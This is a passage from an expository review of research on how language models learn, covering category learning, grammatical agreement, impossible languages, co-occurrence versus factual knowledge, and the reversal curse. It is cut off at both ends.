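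More convincing evidence comes from the mistakes of one model, which learned a relation between categories before it learned which tokens follow each other. At step 15,000, its 40 most probable tokens after a P11 token were the 40 Q tokens, but with the four quarters mixed together, so that some tokens that never follow P11 ranked above others that do. A table of adjacent pairs could not produce this error, because it would contain no pairs of P11 with the quarters that never follow it.

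The size of the possible improvement may explain the order, since the network first learned the distinctions that help prediction most. Compared with guessing evenly among all 170 tokens, knowing the broad categories saves about 2 bits at each of three positions, or 6 bits per string. Learning the halves saves 1 more bit when predicting P and 1 when predicting Q, while learning the quarters saves 1 more bit only when predicting Q. The network was tiny, with one attention head and vectors of four numbers, so limited capacity may also have delayed learning the finer distinctions. The step counts don't translate directly to a large model.

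Evidence from English supports the same conclusion but is open to dispute. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) compared verbs that take a recipient, such as "give", with verbs of motion. During training, GPT-2's predictions separated the two classes before they separated individual verbs within a class. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) puts the gap between these two stages at about 50 steps, but replies that models that store only individual examples can show the same order. The order therefore doesn't prove that a network has formed an abstract class.

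### Do the two findings agree?

In the n-gram studies, models learned short contexts first, while in the nested grammar, the model learned broad categories first. Neither result is a special case of the other. In the nested grammar, the P token just before Q is enough to determine the category, the half and the quarter, so context length can't explain why the model learned them in that order.

Both results do fit a more general description, in which training splits large groups of contexts into smaller ones. A model that predicts from word frequency alone treats every context alike. A model that uses word pairs groups contexts by their last word, and one that uses triplets splits those groups by their second-to-last word. In the nested grammar, the model at first treats every context ending in a P token alike and later separates P1 from P2.

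If this is right, models trained on real text should learn broad word classes early, without first learning longer n-grams. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a Pythia model with 410 million weights. The model's output was closest to plain token frequencies at step 256. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained to read parts of speech from the model's vectors, corrected for memorised words, rose fastest around step 500, so the two kinds of learning overlapped. However, the model may not use a category just because a classifier can read it. Classifiers got better at predicting whether an upcoming verb should be singular or plural at around step 300, but the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest at around step 1,400.

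Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, offer a reason for the overlap. They worked out mathematically what the first training steps write into the weights of a transformer without feedforward networks. The output weights come to resemble a table of pairs, in which the entry for token *i* followed by token *j* is

$$P(i)\,P(j\mid i)-\frac{P(i)}{V}$$

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The first term is the joint probability of the pair. For the 1,000 pairs in the first section and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, X would score about 0.10 after B but only 0.04 after A, although A predicts X far better. Common tokens simply cause more adjustments. At the very start of training, then, a transformer does favour frequent co-occurrence, before further training brings its predictions closer to the conditional probabilities.

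Multiplying the same table by itself also gives word classes, because it shows which tokens tend to follow the same words. In the children's stories, this groups "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared". A model can therefore start to form categories from pair statistics without first learning longer runs. Im and colleagues also find a third ingredient, which records words that occur earlier in the same text, such as "pond" before "fish".

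Their equations also suggest why models learn short contexts first. If *s* is the number of steps and η the learning rate, the pair table grows in proportion to *s*η, while the weights that direct attention grow roughly as (*s*η)⁴/8. When *s*η is 0.1, the second factor is only about 0.00001. The vectors and attention weights of Pythia-1.4B, which also has feedforward networks, closely matched the predicted patterns early in training, then gradually departed from them.

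The term "coarse-to-fine learning" still doesn't specify which split models learn first when the broader one requires more context. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained ten models on each of six orders of the categories, always with Q last, and found the same progression. In some orders the information about quarters was further back, but predicting the broad category Q never required more context than predicting its parts. A decisive test would use a distant token to determine the category and the last token to determine the finer group.

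### How rare contexts borrow from similar ones

Splitting contexts into smaller groups leaves less evidence about each. Statisticians handle this with adaptive partial pooling, which combines the record of one context with the average for similar contexts:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{n}{n+k}\,p_{\text{own}}+\frac{k}{n+k}\,p_{\text{group}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the context has occurred. The number *k* is the variance of observations within a context divided by the variance between contexts, so it is large when similar contexts behave alike. Suppose a word has followed a context 80% of the time but follows similar contexts only 30% of the time on average:

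| Times the context has occurred | Similar contexts behave much alike (*k* = 45) | Similar contexts differ more (*k* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 45 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

With only five observations and very similar contexts, the estimate stays close to the group's 0.30. More observations or less similar contexts move it towards 0.80.

Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, tested whether GPT-2 does something similar by giving the already trained model new three-token strings. The first token was one the model had never seen, the second was X or Y, and the third was A or B. The probability of A depended partly on the second token and partly on the first. Some first tokens were common in these strings and others rare, so a good learner should have relied on the group average mainly for the rare ones.

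After one pass through the data, GPT-2 had learned the effect of X and Y but treated all contexts with the same second token alike. It had therefore learned both the shorter context and the broader group first, which coincide in this experiment. Over later passes it learned to distinguish individual contexts, and it relied more on the group when a context was rare or when the group's members behaved alike. Its predictions were closest to the true probabilities after 11 passes, when they also resembled those of a standard statistical model that uses partial pooling, though the statistical model was still more accurate.

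With further training, GPT-2 came to rely too heavily on even the rarest contexts, and by the fortieth pass, how rare a context was no longer made a significant difference. Kapatsinski suspects that large language models also come to rely too heavily on rare contexts, and argues that a larger corpus from the same grammar would have exactly the same effect as repeated passes. That doesn't follow, because new text adds new examples of each context. The frequencies observed in that context then get closer to the true probabilities, so the model should rely on them more. Repeating the same five observations instead makes the model more confident in any chance patterns they contain.

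## Do models learn grammatical relations that word counts cannot reveal?

In ordinary English, word counts and grammar usually predict the same words. A model that writes "the dogs are" may have learned that plural nouns take plural verbs, or only that "dogs" often comes just before "are". Wang and colleagues separated these two possibilities with the artificial language of seven-token strings from the first section, where tokens of category M appear with the order BAA and tokens of category N appear with ABA.

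### A language with balanced counts

The strings come in six types. U stands for a filler token, which the program picks at random from a set of 100.

| Share of all strings | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | BAA and an M | M U B A A U U |
| 20% | ABA and an N | U A B A U U N |
| 16% | An M and an N | U N U U M U U |
| 4% | An M | U U U U U M U |
| 4% | An N | N U U U U U U |
| 36% | Only filler | U U U U U U U |

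The last four types make M and N independent of each other. With only the first two types, M and N would never appear in the same string, and a model could tell them apart from that alone.

Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer to fill in two hidden tokens per string, using the tokens on both sides. They saved it every 200 iterations and checked whether the tokens' vectors formed clusters. By iteration 4,000 the model had separated A tokens from B tokens, but M and N still formed one cluster. By iteration 39,200 it had separated M from N as well.

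They trained a control model on a version of the language in which every BAA became ABA, so that M and N had the same surroundings. It trained for 1.5 million iterations, 15 times as long as the first model, and never separated M from N. The first model must therefore have used the order of the A's and B's. Networks of two other sizes gave the same results.

A model might not use a difference between its vectors, so Wang and colleagues also tested the models' predictions. They took strings held back from training and hid the tokens on either side of a B and an A, leaving "_ B A _". An A belongs in the second gap if the string contains an M, which makes the run BAA, and in the first gap if it contains an N, which makes the run ABA. Averaged over 100 models, the probability of an A token in the correct gap approached 1.

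Counts of adjacent pairs reveal part of the difference between M and N, but they can't explain this result. Under the stated procedure, half the test strings have no M or N next to either gap. A model that had learned only adjacent pairs would score at chance on those strings, so its average could not exceed about 0.75.

The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a relation that pair co-occurrence does not contain. But the model could still have learned it by counting longer sequences, because a table of ordered triples would also show that M goes with BAA and never with ABA. Wang and colleagues argue that only categories can explain success on new strings. A model that had memorised particular tokens could also have succeeded, because each M token occurred about 18 times in training with any given B-A pair from a BAA run, and another A token always followed the pair. The clusters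 make categories the more likely explanation.

The models were also tiny, with vectors of at most 64 numbers and a vocabulary of 180 ordinary tokens. They show what a transformer can learn from a clean language, but tests on real language are needed to find out what larger models learn from text.

### Agreement across other nouns

Subject-verb agreement in English is a natural test of the same kind. In "The slogan on the posters was", the verb agrees with "slogan", even though the plural noun "posters" comes just before it and "posters were" is a more common pair than "posters was". Linguists call a noun like "posters" an attractor because it leads people into agreement errors. To test a model, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "was" and "were".

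In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. According to *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018), these networks made more errors as the number of attractors grew. People completing similar sentences also made many more errors when there was an attractor.

A model could still use familiar combinations, such as "dog" and "barks", even when other words come between them. Nonsense sentences remove these cues. In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, and argued that any statistical model would treat both as equally remote from English because neither had ever occurred. But most language models give the grammatical order a higher probability, as *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the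 Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) points out.

*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) tested recurrent networks on agreement in four languages, using both real and nonsense sentences. The networks beat strong baselines even on the nonsense sentences and came close to human performance. The constructions tested were rare, appearing in an average of 0.8% of sentences in Hebrew, where they were most common, so memorising frequent sequences would not have been enough.

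Current transformers also prefer the agreeing verb, but attractors still affect them. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found no overall sign that attractors made the correct verb less probable. But after a singular subject, a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the incorrect "were" by about 2.4 bits, making it roughly five times as probable. Both results can hold because the incorrect verb starts out improbable. If "were" rises from 1% to 5%, the probability of "was" may hardly change.

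*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4, when asked directly whether sentences were grammatical, judged them better than people did. Models trained only to predict the next token seem unable to answer such questions, although the probabilities they assign do distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that failures on complex sentences may mean that models use many specific patterns instead of a general agreement rule. But people struggle with the same sentences, so these errors are weak evidence that models lack such a rule. A better test is to give a model a noun it has no counts for.

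Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, added a singular and a plural noun for an invented animal to two Qwen3-VL models, which accept pictures as well as text. The captions were identical except for the noun, as in "Look at the [noun]", and only the picture showed whether there was one animal or several. They froze all each model's existing weights, so training could adjust only the vectors of the two new nouns.

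They then tested the models on 2,800 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the verb was singular or plural, with up to three attractors before the verb. Both models chose the right verb more often than chance at every distance, though less often than with real nouns. Their accuracy fell as the number of attractors increased.

The text had never paired the new nouns with "is", "are" or any other word that reveals number. The models must have used the pictures to place the nouns in categories they already had, then applied what they had learned about those categories. The new nouns' vectors moved towards those of known singular and plural nouns during training, which fits this explanation. The models had presumably formed the categories from co-occurrence in text, so a model that learns from co-occurrence can still go beyond it.

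A network's training task also affects what it learns. English speakers turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front, even though "can" comes first in the sentence. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study in which recurrent networks, trained to turn statements into questions, learned a rule based on word order instead of sentence structure. In 2025 another group used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and the models learned the structural rule.

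### Training on shuffled text

Success on a language benchmark doesn't always require grammar. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on sentences whose words they had shuffled. After further training on specific tasks, these models still scored well on many benchmarks, including some designed to be hard for models that ignore word order. They also did surprisingly well on some tests of whether a model's vectors contain syntactic information.

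Sinha and colleagues concluded that such models owe most of their success to higher-order co-occurrence (which groups of words appear together). This weakened earlier claims that a high benchmark score showed knowledge of sentence structure. But it shows only that many benchmarks couldn't detect whether models trained on normal text used word order, not that those models ignore it. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 that word order does matter, and that even models trained on shuffled text learn something about it.

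Higher-order co-occurrence statistics also capture more than pairs of words. For example, the words likely to appear near "bank" change when "river" is also in the sentence. This is true whichever comes first, so a model could learn it from shuffled sentences.

Word order matters more for predicting the next token than it did for those benchmarks. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' perplexity on ordinary and shuffled English. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.2 on ordinary text and 42.7 on randomly shuffled text, a difference of log₂(42.7/23.2), or 0.88 bits per token. Some of this difference comes from fixed phrases such as "New York", which a bigram model would also learn.

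### Removing the examples

The training data of a model trained on trillions of tokens may include almost any construction, so Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, controlled what their models were trained on. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" precedes a plural noun. They found 2,448 of these in a collection of 100 million words, removed them all and trained new transformers on the rest.

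The test had 2,027 sentences that had not appeared in training. To get one right, a model had to score the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Transformers trained on the full text | about 70% |
| Transformers trained without the construction | 47% |
| Models counting runs of two or four tokens, full text | 0% |

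Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent, each with a 50% chance of success. But every comparison involves the same correct phrase, so they aren't independent, and a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The transformers that had never seen the construction scored well above both figures.

The models seem to have learned the construction from related phrases. English has phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. Removing related patterns like this one made the unseen construction 36.5% less probable on average, while removing the same amount of other text had much less effect. Misra and Mahowald also replaced the construction with a scrambled version, "five beautiful a days". Models that saw the scrambled phrases often in training got only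 37% right on the matching test, a lower score than models got on the real construction without ever seeing it.

Studies of other constructions found similar results. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) removed a wide range of constructions one at a time and found that accuracy usually fell only slightly, in both transformers and recurrent networks. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect of removing direct examples. Performance on forming questions even improved, perhaps because the removed sentences were long and complex.

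In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) excluded the direct examples of each of 15 grammatical patterns and estimated how strongly every other sentence had pushed the model towards the correct form. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of these sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model. For all 15 patterns, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points.

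The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but they were a median of 4.7 times as likely as random sentences to meet at least some of the pattern's structural conditions. Removing sentences chosen for their shared vocabulary hurt performance less than removing the influential ones. This is good evidence that the models had learned from similar structure and not just from similar words. The largest losses came in patterns that the models had not learned well, so the median is a poor guide to how much well-learned grammar depends on such sentences.

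Some patterns do need direct examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the earlier removal experiments used. They chose four patterns that seemed likely to depend on specific examples. At the two largest training sizes, removing those examples lowered accuracy to roughly chance or below for three of the four patterns. The clearest case is words such as "anymore", which most English speakers accept in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". Accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, although the test had only 100 pairs of sentences.

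The results for another pattern, word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?", are harder to interpret. With 1.3 billion tokens of training text, the model scored only 39%, already below chance, before Sindlinger and colleagues removed any examples, so a further drop doesn't show that it had relied on them.

The two sets of findings are compatible. "A beautiful five days" combines words that remain common after every example of the construction is removed, and a model can learn how to combine them from similar phrases. Removing the normal uses of "anymore" probably leaves a model with little evidence about that word. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Oba and colleagues in which models learned how to use an invented word from direct examples such as "[word] loves herself", but not from longer sentences such as "[word] helping the child loves herself". Models can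 extend a structure beyond its examples, but how far depends on the structure and on the rest of their training data.

### Languages that no human speaks

If a network learns English grammar because it is suited to human language, it should have trouble with grammar unlike that of any human language. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, retrained one of the recurrent networks from the nonsense-sentence study on English Wikipedia text they had altered in three ways. Each change began at a random point in the sentence, marked by a special token.

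| What followed the marker | Example | Agreement accuracy (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences, no marker | The man whose dog barks likes apples | 79.3% ± 2.5 |
| The rest of the sentence, reversed | The man whose dog [marker] apples likes barks | 79.3% ± 1.6 |
| One word 23 times, then the rest | The dog [marker] bark bark … bark barks | 73.2% ± 4.6 |
| The rest, with every word swapped for another by a fixed list | The man whose dog [marker] and copy Simpson | 75.6% ± 1.7 |

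None of the differences was significant, but the experiment had so few training runs that it could have missed a drop of several points. Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network has no bias towards the grammars humans use. When they examined its weights, they found that it distinguished singular from plural within individual sentences but had no single concept of agreement covering all of them.

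Juan Toro, who had tested rats on streams of syllables, concludes instead in *Insights from Animals to Build Better Artificial Language Learners* that the models in this experiment are repeating particular word pairs regardless of linguistic structure, but the results don't support that. In the second altered language, "barks" came after 23 repetitions of "bark", the wrong form. A network that had learned only adjacent pairs would have expected another "bark". To succeed, this one had to learn a conditional relation, which no human language uses, between the verb and a noun more than 20 words back.

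Humans may be able to learn such rules. Mitchell and Bowers describe a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, who taught German speakers versions of Italian and Japanese with unnatural rules, such as putting the word for "not" after the third word of every sentence. They learned these rules, but responded faster with the natural ones. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region associated with language, accompanied learning of the natural rules, but it tended to be lower when people did better on the unnatural ones. But in an earlier experiment with an invented language, nobody mastered a rule that put a marker of emphasis on the third word.

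In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors cited Mitchell and Bowers's paper to argue that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it. English was the easiest to learn. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell replied that only two of the altered languages were much harder, one with randomly ordered words and one with a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length. The first has no order to learn, and the second has many separate orders, so any learner should find them hard. Futrell and Mahowald answered in 2026 that every altered language had been harder than English.

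Both statements can be true, because the size of the difference varies so much. Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and with larger models. Their table gives the increase in perplexity over ordinary English:

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence reversed | 1.1% | −0.5% | – | – |
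| Sentence reversed in part | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| A fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

The chain rule from the first section explains why reversing text can raise perplexity so little. The probability of a sentence is the product of its words' conditional probabilities in either direction, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on English read backwards. It would also do equally well on a fixed shuffle, because each English sentence still corresponds to exactly one shuffled string. Any increase in perplexity on these languages therefore measures how hard the rule is for the model to learn. A random shuffle, by contrast, adds uncertainty that no learner can remove.

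Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the sentences keep their meaning. The fixed shuffle is a clear exception, with a 17% gap even in their largest model. Scale also helps less steadily than they suggest. Within the Qwen family, this gap stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and shrank only at 14 billion. The larger models had also been trained on vast amounts of ordinary text before encountering the altered languages, so their success doesn't show how easily a new learner would acquire these languages.

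English may also be atypical. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). That count weights small and large differences equally and combines quite different alterations. Swapping each token with its neighbour made eight of the nine languages harder. Full reversal made only two harder. Swapping the first and third tokens of each sentence, which leaves most of it intact, also made only two harder.

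*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found that GPT-2 learned reversed text much less well than normal text, but it used only one training run for each language. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) found the more usual pattern, in which models learned natural language better than a shuffled version but not better than every impossible alternative.

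The languages that are hardest for models to learn are mostly those that separate words which normally occur close together. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) therefore suggests that models are biased towards information locality, meaning they learn more easily when the words that best predict each other are close together. Human languages tend to have this property, so the bias helps with all of them. It also explains why reversal is easy, since reversing a sentence leaves every word next to the same neighbours. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) argues for using models to find out which biases help with learning language, rather than giving them a pass-or-fail test of whether they resemble humans.

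Locality alone doesn't give a model hierarchical grammar, in which rules apply to phrases. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hierarchical grammars with linear ones, whose rules apply to numbered positions, and found that large models judged sentences more accurately under hierarchical rules. The advantage shrank with made-up words but remained in every model, so familiar vocabulary can explain only part of it. The rest may come from the models' design or their earlier training on human language. Training models from scratch on equal amounts of both kinds of grammar would help to separate these two explanations.

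## Are facts stored as relations or as pairs of words?

In "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", the relation "capital" connects a subject, Canada, with an object, Ottawa. A model that completes this sentence correctly may have learned the relation, or only that "Ottawa" is common in texts about Canada. "Toronto" is common in those texts too, so a model that relies on pairs of words should sometimes name the wrong city.

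### Predicting what a model recalls

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compared four models' recall of facts with the number of training documents that contained both the subject and the object of each fact. The facts covered 41 relations, such as birthplaces and owners. The models had 125 million to 6 billion weights and were all trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection.

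The models recalled a fact more often when its object appeared in a larger share of the documents that mentioned its subject. Larger models and models trained further on such facts did better overall, but the correlation remained. Picking the object of the right kind that shared the most documents with the subject gave the right answer for about 60% of facts, and the largest of the four models did no better.

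These results don't show that the models store pair counts. A text that states a fact usually contains both its subject and its object, so a model that had learned relations would also do best on the most frequently stated facts. The counting method also can't separate joint from conditional probability, because both rank a subject's possible objects in the same order. The conditional probability is each pair's count divided by the number of documents that mention the subject, and that number is the same for every object.

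The models' mistakes are better evidence. The table lists three mistakes by the largest model, with the number of documents in which each answer appeared with the subject.

| Sentence to complete | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

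In 38% of the model's mistakes, its wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. This figure rose from 0% for the most common pairs to 95% for the rarest. Much of the rise is inevitable, because when the correct answer hardly ever appears with the subject, almost any wrong answer appears with the subject more often. But for the rarest pairs, the wrong answers appeared in an average of 26% of the documents that mention the subject, compared with 1% for the correct answers. A model that relied on how often words appear together would make these mistakes, but a model that defaulted to well-known names such as London might make them too.

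Kang and Choi then removed up to half of the facts from a training set, starting with those whose object was most predictable from the subject, and trained on the rest. Compared with removing facts at random, this helped the largest model memorise the rare facts that remained but made it worse at the common ones. It made hardly any difference to facts outside the training set. One person's birthplace gives no clue to another's, so filtering could have helped with these unseen facts only by making the model rely less on pair frequency in general, and it did not.

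### Stating a fact indirectly

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, varied how the training text expressed each fact. They invented facts about countries, their capitals and the animals those cities were famous for. One set of texts stated each fact directly, in ten phrasings, and the other implied it through a temporary attribute. In their illustration with real cities, London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and the capital of France is coloured green.

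They trained already pretrained models on one set or the other, then asked several kinds of question. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights:

| Question | After direct statements | After indirect statements |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
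| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on direct statements also gave the right city about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the sentence without "not". Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models had learned mainly co-occurrence, and that training on the indirect texts produced a factual association. The co-occurrence they describe is closer to a conditional probability than to a pair count, because the models had learned which word follows a particular phrase, though they could do little else with the fact.

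To find where the two kinds of knowledge were stored, Zhang and colleagues restored the original weights in some layers and checked which abilities disappeared. Answers to the simple question depended on the middle layers after training on direct statements, but on the lowest third of the layers after training on indirect ones. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third in both cases.

The lower layers hold more than factual associations, however. When Zhang and colleagues trained just those layers on direct statements, the model still answered every simple question but scored only 51.2% on multiple choice. Training the whole model, resetting the upper two-thirds and training again raised the multiple-choice score from 58.2% to 71.3%, still far below the score after training on indirect statements.

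Zhang and colleagues think that the indirect texts work because they remove the co-occurrence between subject and object. The texts do remove it within a passage, since France appears with all three cities. But if each passage adds its own wrong cities at random, as their description suggests, Paris still appears with France in more passages than any other city, so document counts like those of Kang and Choi would give the right answer.

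A more likely explanation is what the model has to predict. After "The capital city of France is coloured in", the next word is "green". To predict it, the model must recall the capital and then look up that city's colour in the passage, so training rewards using the fact to work out something else. The passages also resemble multiple-choice questions, which may explain some of the improvement on those. This resemblance explains less well the improvement on questions that combine two facts. On questions that combined real facts recently added to Wikipedia, indirect statements raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.6%.

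With longer training, models can also learn more than which words occur together. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained networks on child-directed speech, with separate tokens for spoken words and for things in the surroundings. Early in training, the number of times a word's two tokens occurred together partly explained how well a network had linked them, but later improvements diverged from these counts.

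In a more artificial experiment, described in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute. In 99% of sequences both pairings were correct, and in the rest both attributes were random. The networks memorised the correct pairings within about 1,000 training steps. Their internal states began to separate sequences with a true first statement from those with a false one only after about 7,500 steps. This separation let the networks lower their confidence in the second statement when the first was false. A table of subjects and their attributes would not contain this dependency between the statements. Learning it reduces prediction loss by only about 0.08 bits per sequence, which may be why it took so much longer.

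### The reversal curse

Two of the questions about Copperton run in opposite directions, from city to animal and from animal to city. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model can learn a fact in one direction and fail completely in the other. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious people, with 30 phrasings of each fact. Some facts always had the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always had the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model examples of reversal.

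| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on text that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. This held for all four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights.

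The same asymmetry appears, though more weakly, with real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues suspect that few texts mention the parent first, but they could not check GPT-4's training data.

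This result is evidence against the view that language models learn only which words occur together. A name and a description have the same co-occurrence count whichever comes first, so a learner that relied on such counts would answer both questions equally well. GPT-3 had instead learned a conditional probability, which depends on which comes first.

The failure still shows that the model had not fully learned the relation. Each description fitted only one person, so it was enough to identify that person. Someone who understands that Daphne Barrington is the director also knows who the director is. GPT-4 can make this inference when the original sentence is in the prompt, so the problem is in using a fact stored in the weights. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes how the model represents A so that it helps to predict B, but that training step doesn't require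 the model to predict A from B.

Two-way document counts can predict recall even in models that learn each direction separately, because well-known facts appear in both orders somewhere in a large training text.

### Meaning or word order?

Reversing a fact correctly takes more than swapping its two terms. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", since a dog is a mammal but a mammal need not be a dog. If A is the father of B and B is male, then B is the son of A, but a model could fail to infer this because it doesn't know how "father" and "son" are related.

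In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated whether models learn the relation from the effect of word order. They trained small transformers from scratch on relations between invented people. For some people, the text stated the relation in only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the opposite relation but keeps the order, from A to B, while "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation but reverses the order.

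With a small training set, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly, but they did far worse when the order was reversed. They had the same trouble with symmetric relations such as friendship, where the relation word is the same in both directions. For jobs, which appeared in both orders in training, the difference almost vanished. Word order therefore explains the failures better than ignorance of the relations does. But correct answers to the first kind of question are only weak evidence that the models understood "son", because a model might produce them by recalling whose name had followed A's.

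Tests with new names have a similar weakness. The models had to complete prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". With 10,000 training samples, their accuracy was 13.5% when each sample appeared in a single phrasing and 95% when it appeared in ten. But the prompt contains only two names, so a model that gives the one that isn't B is always right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut. They also tested whether models could infer someone's grandfather from two statements about fathers. Accuracy reached 47.6%, but guessing would give 50% if the model only has to choose between the two remaining names.

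### Training in both directions

BERT, an older transformer, learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found it immune to the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry investigated why in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). They compared ordinary left-to-right training with BERT's method and with another left-to-right method, in which the model reads a fact with some words missing and then produces the full version. The models learned the test facts only in the order "A, relation, B" and then had to name A when given B.

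| Facts | Left to right | BERT's method | Left to right, after a copy with gaps | Either alternative, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between 1,000 invented entities | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative. When A was never hidden, the models never had to work out A from B, and they could not reverse a single fact. Being able to read in both directions was therefore not enough, because the model also had to practise the conditional prediction that the reversed question calls for. (The two alternatives are hard to compare with each other on the last two sets of facts, because the models differed in size and earlier training.)

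Coda-Forno and colleagues also argue that the successful models stored the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact. A model's internal state when answering the forward question was far from its state when answering the reversed question, and they found no consistent step from one to the other. The distance alone is weak evidence, since the two states have to produce different words. Coda-Forno and colleagues also accept that a more complicated mapping could connect the two states.

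Experiments with other models also suggest that training direction matters. Zhu and colleagues trained a diffusion language model, which does not generate text strictly from left to right, and found that it answered forward and reversed questions almost equally well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, which made the models much better at answering reversed questions.

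Changing the training data can partly overcome the reversal curse in left-to-right models. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to raise the success rate of a model with a billion weights at reversing facts from near zero to 50%. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts with this data, so predicting the next word does not make the curse unavoidable.

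### When both names are in the prompt

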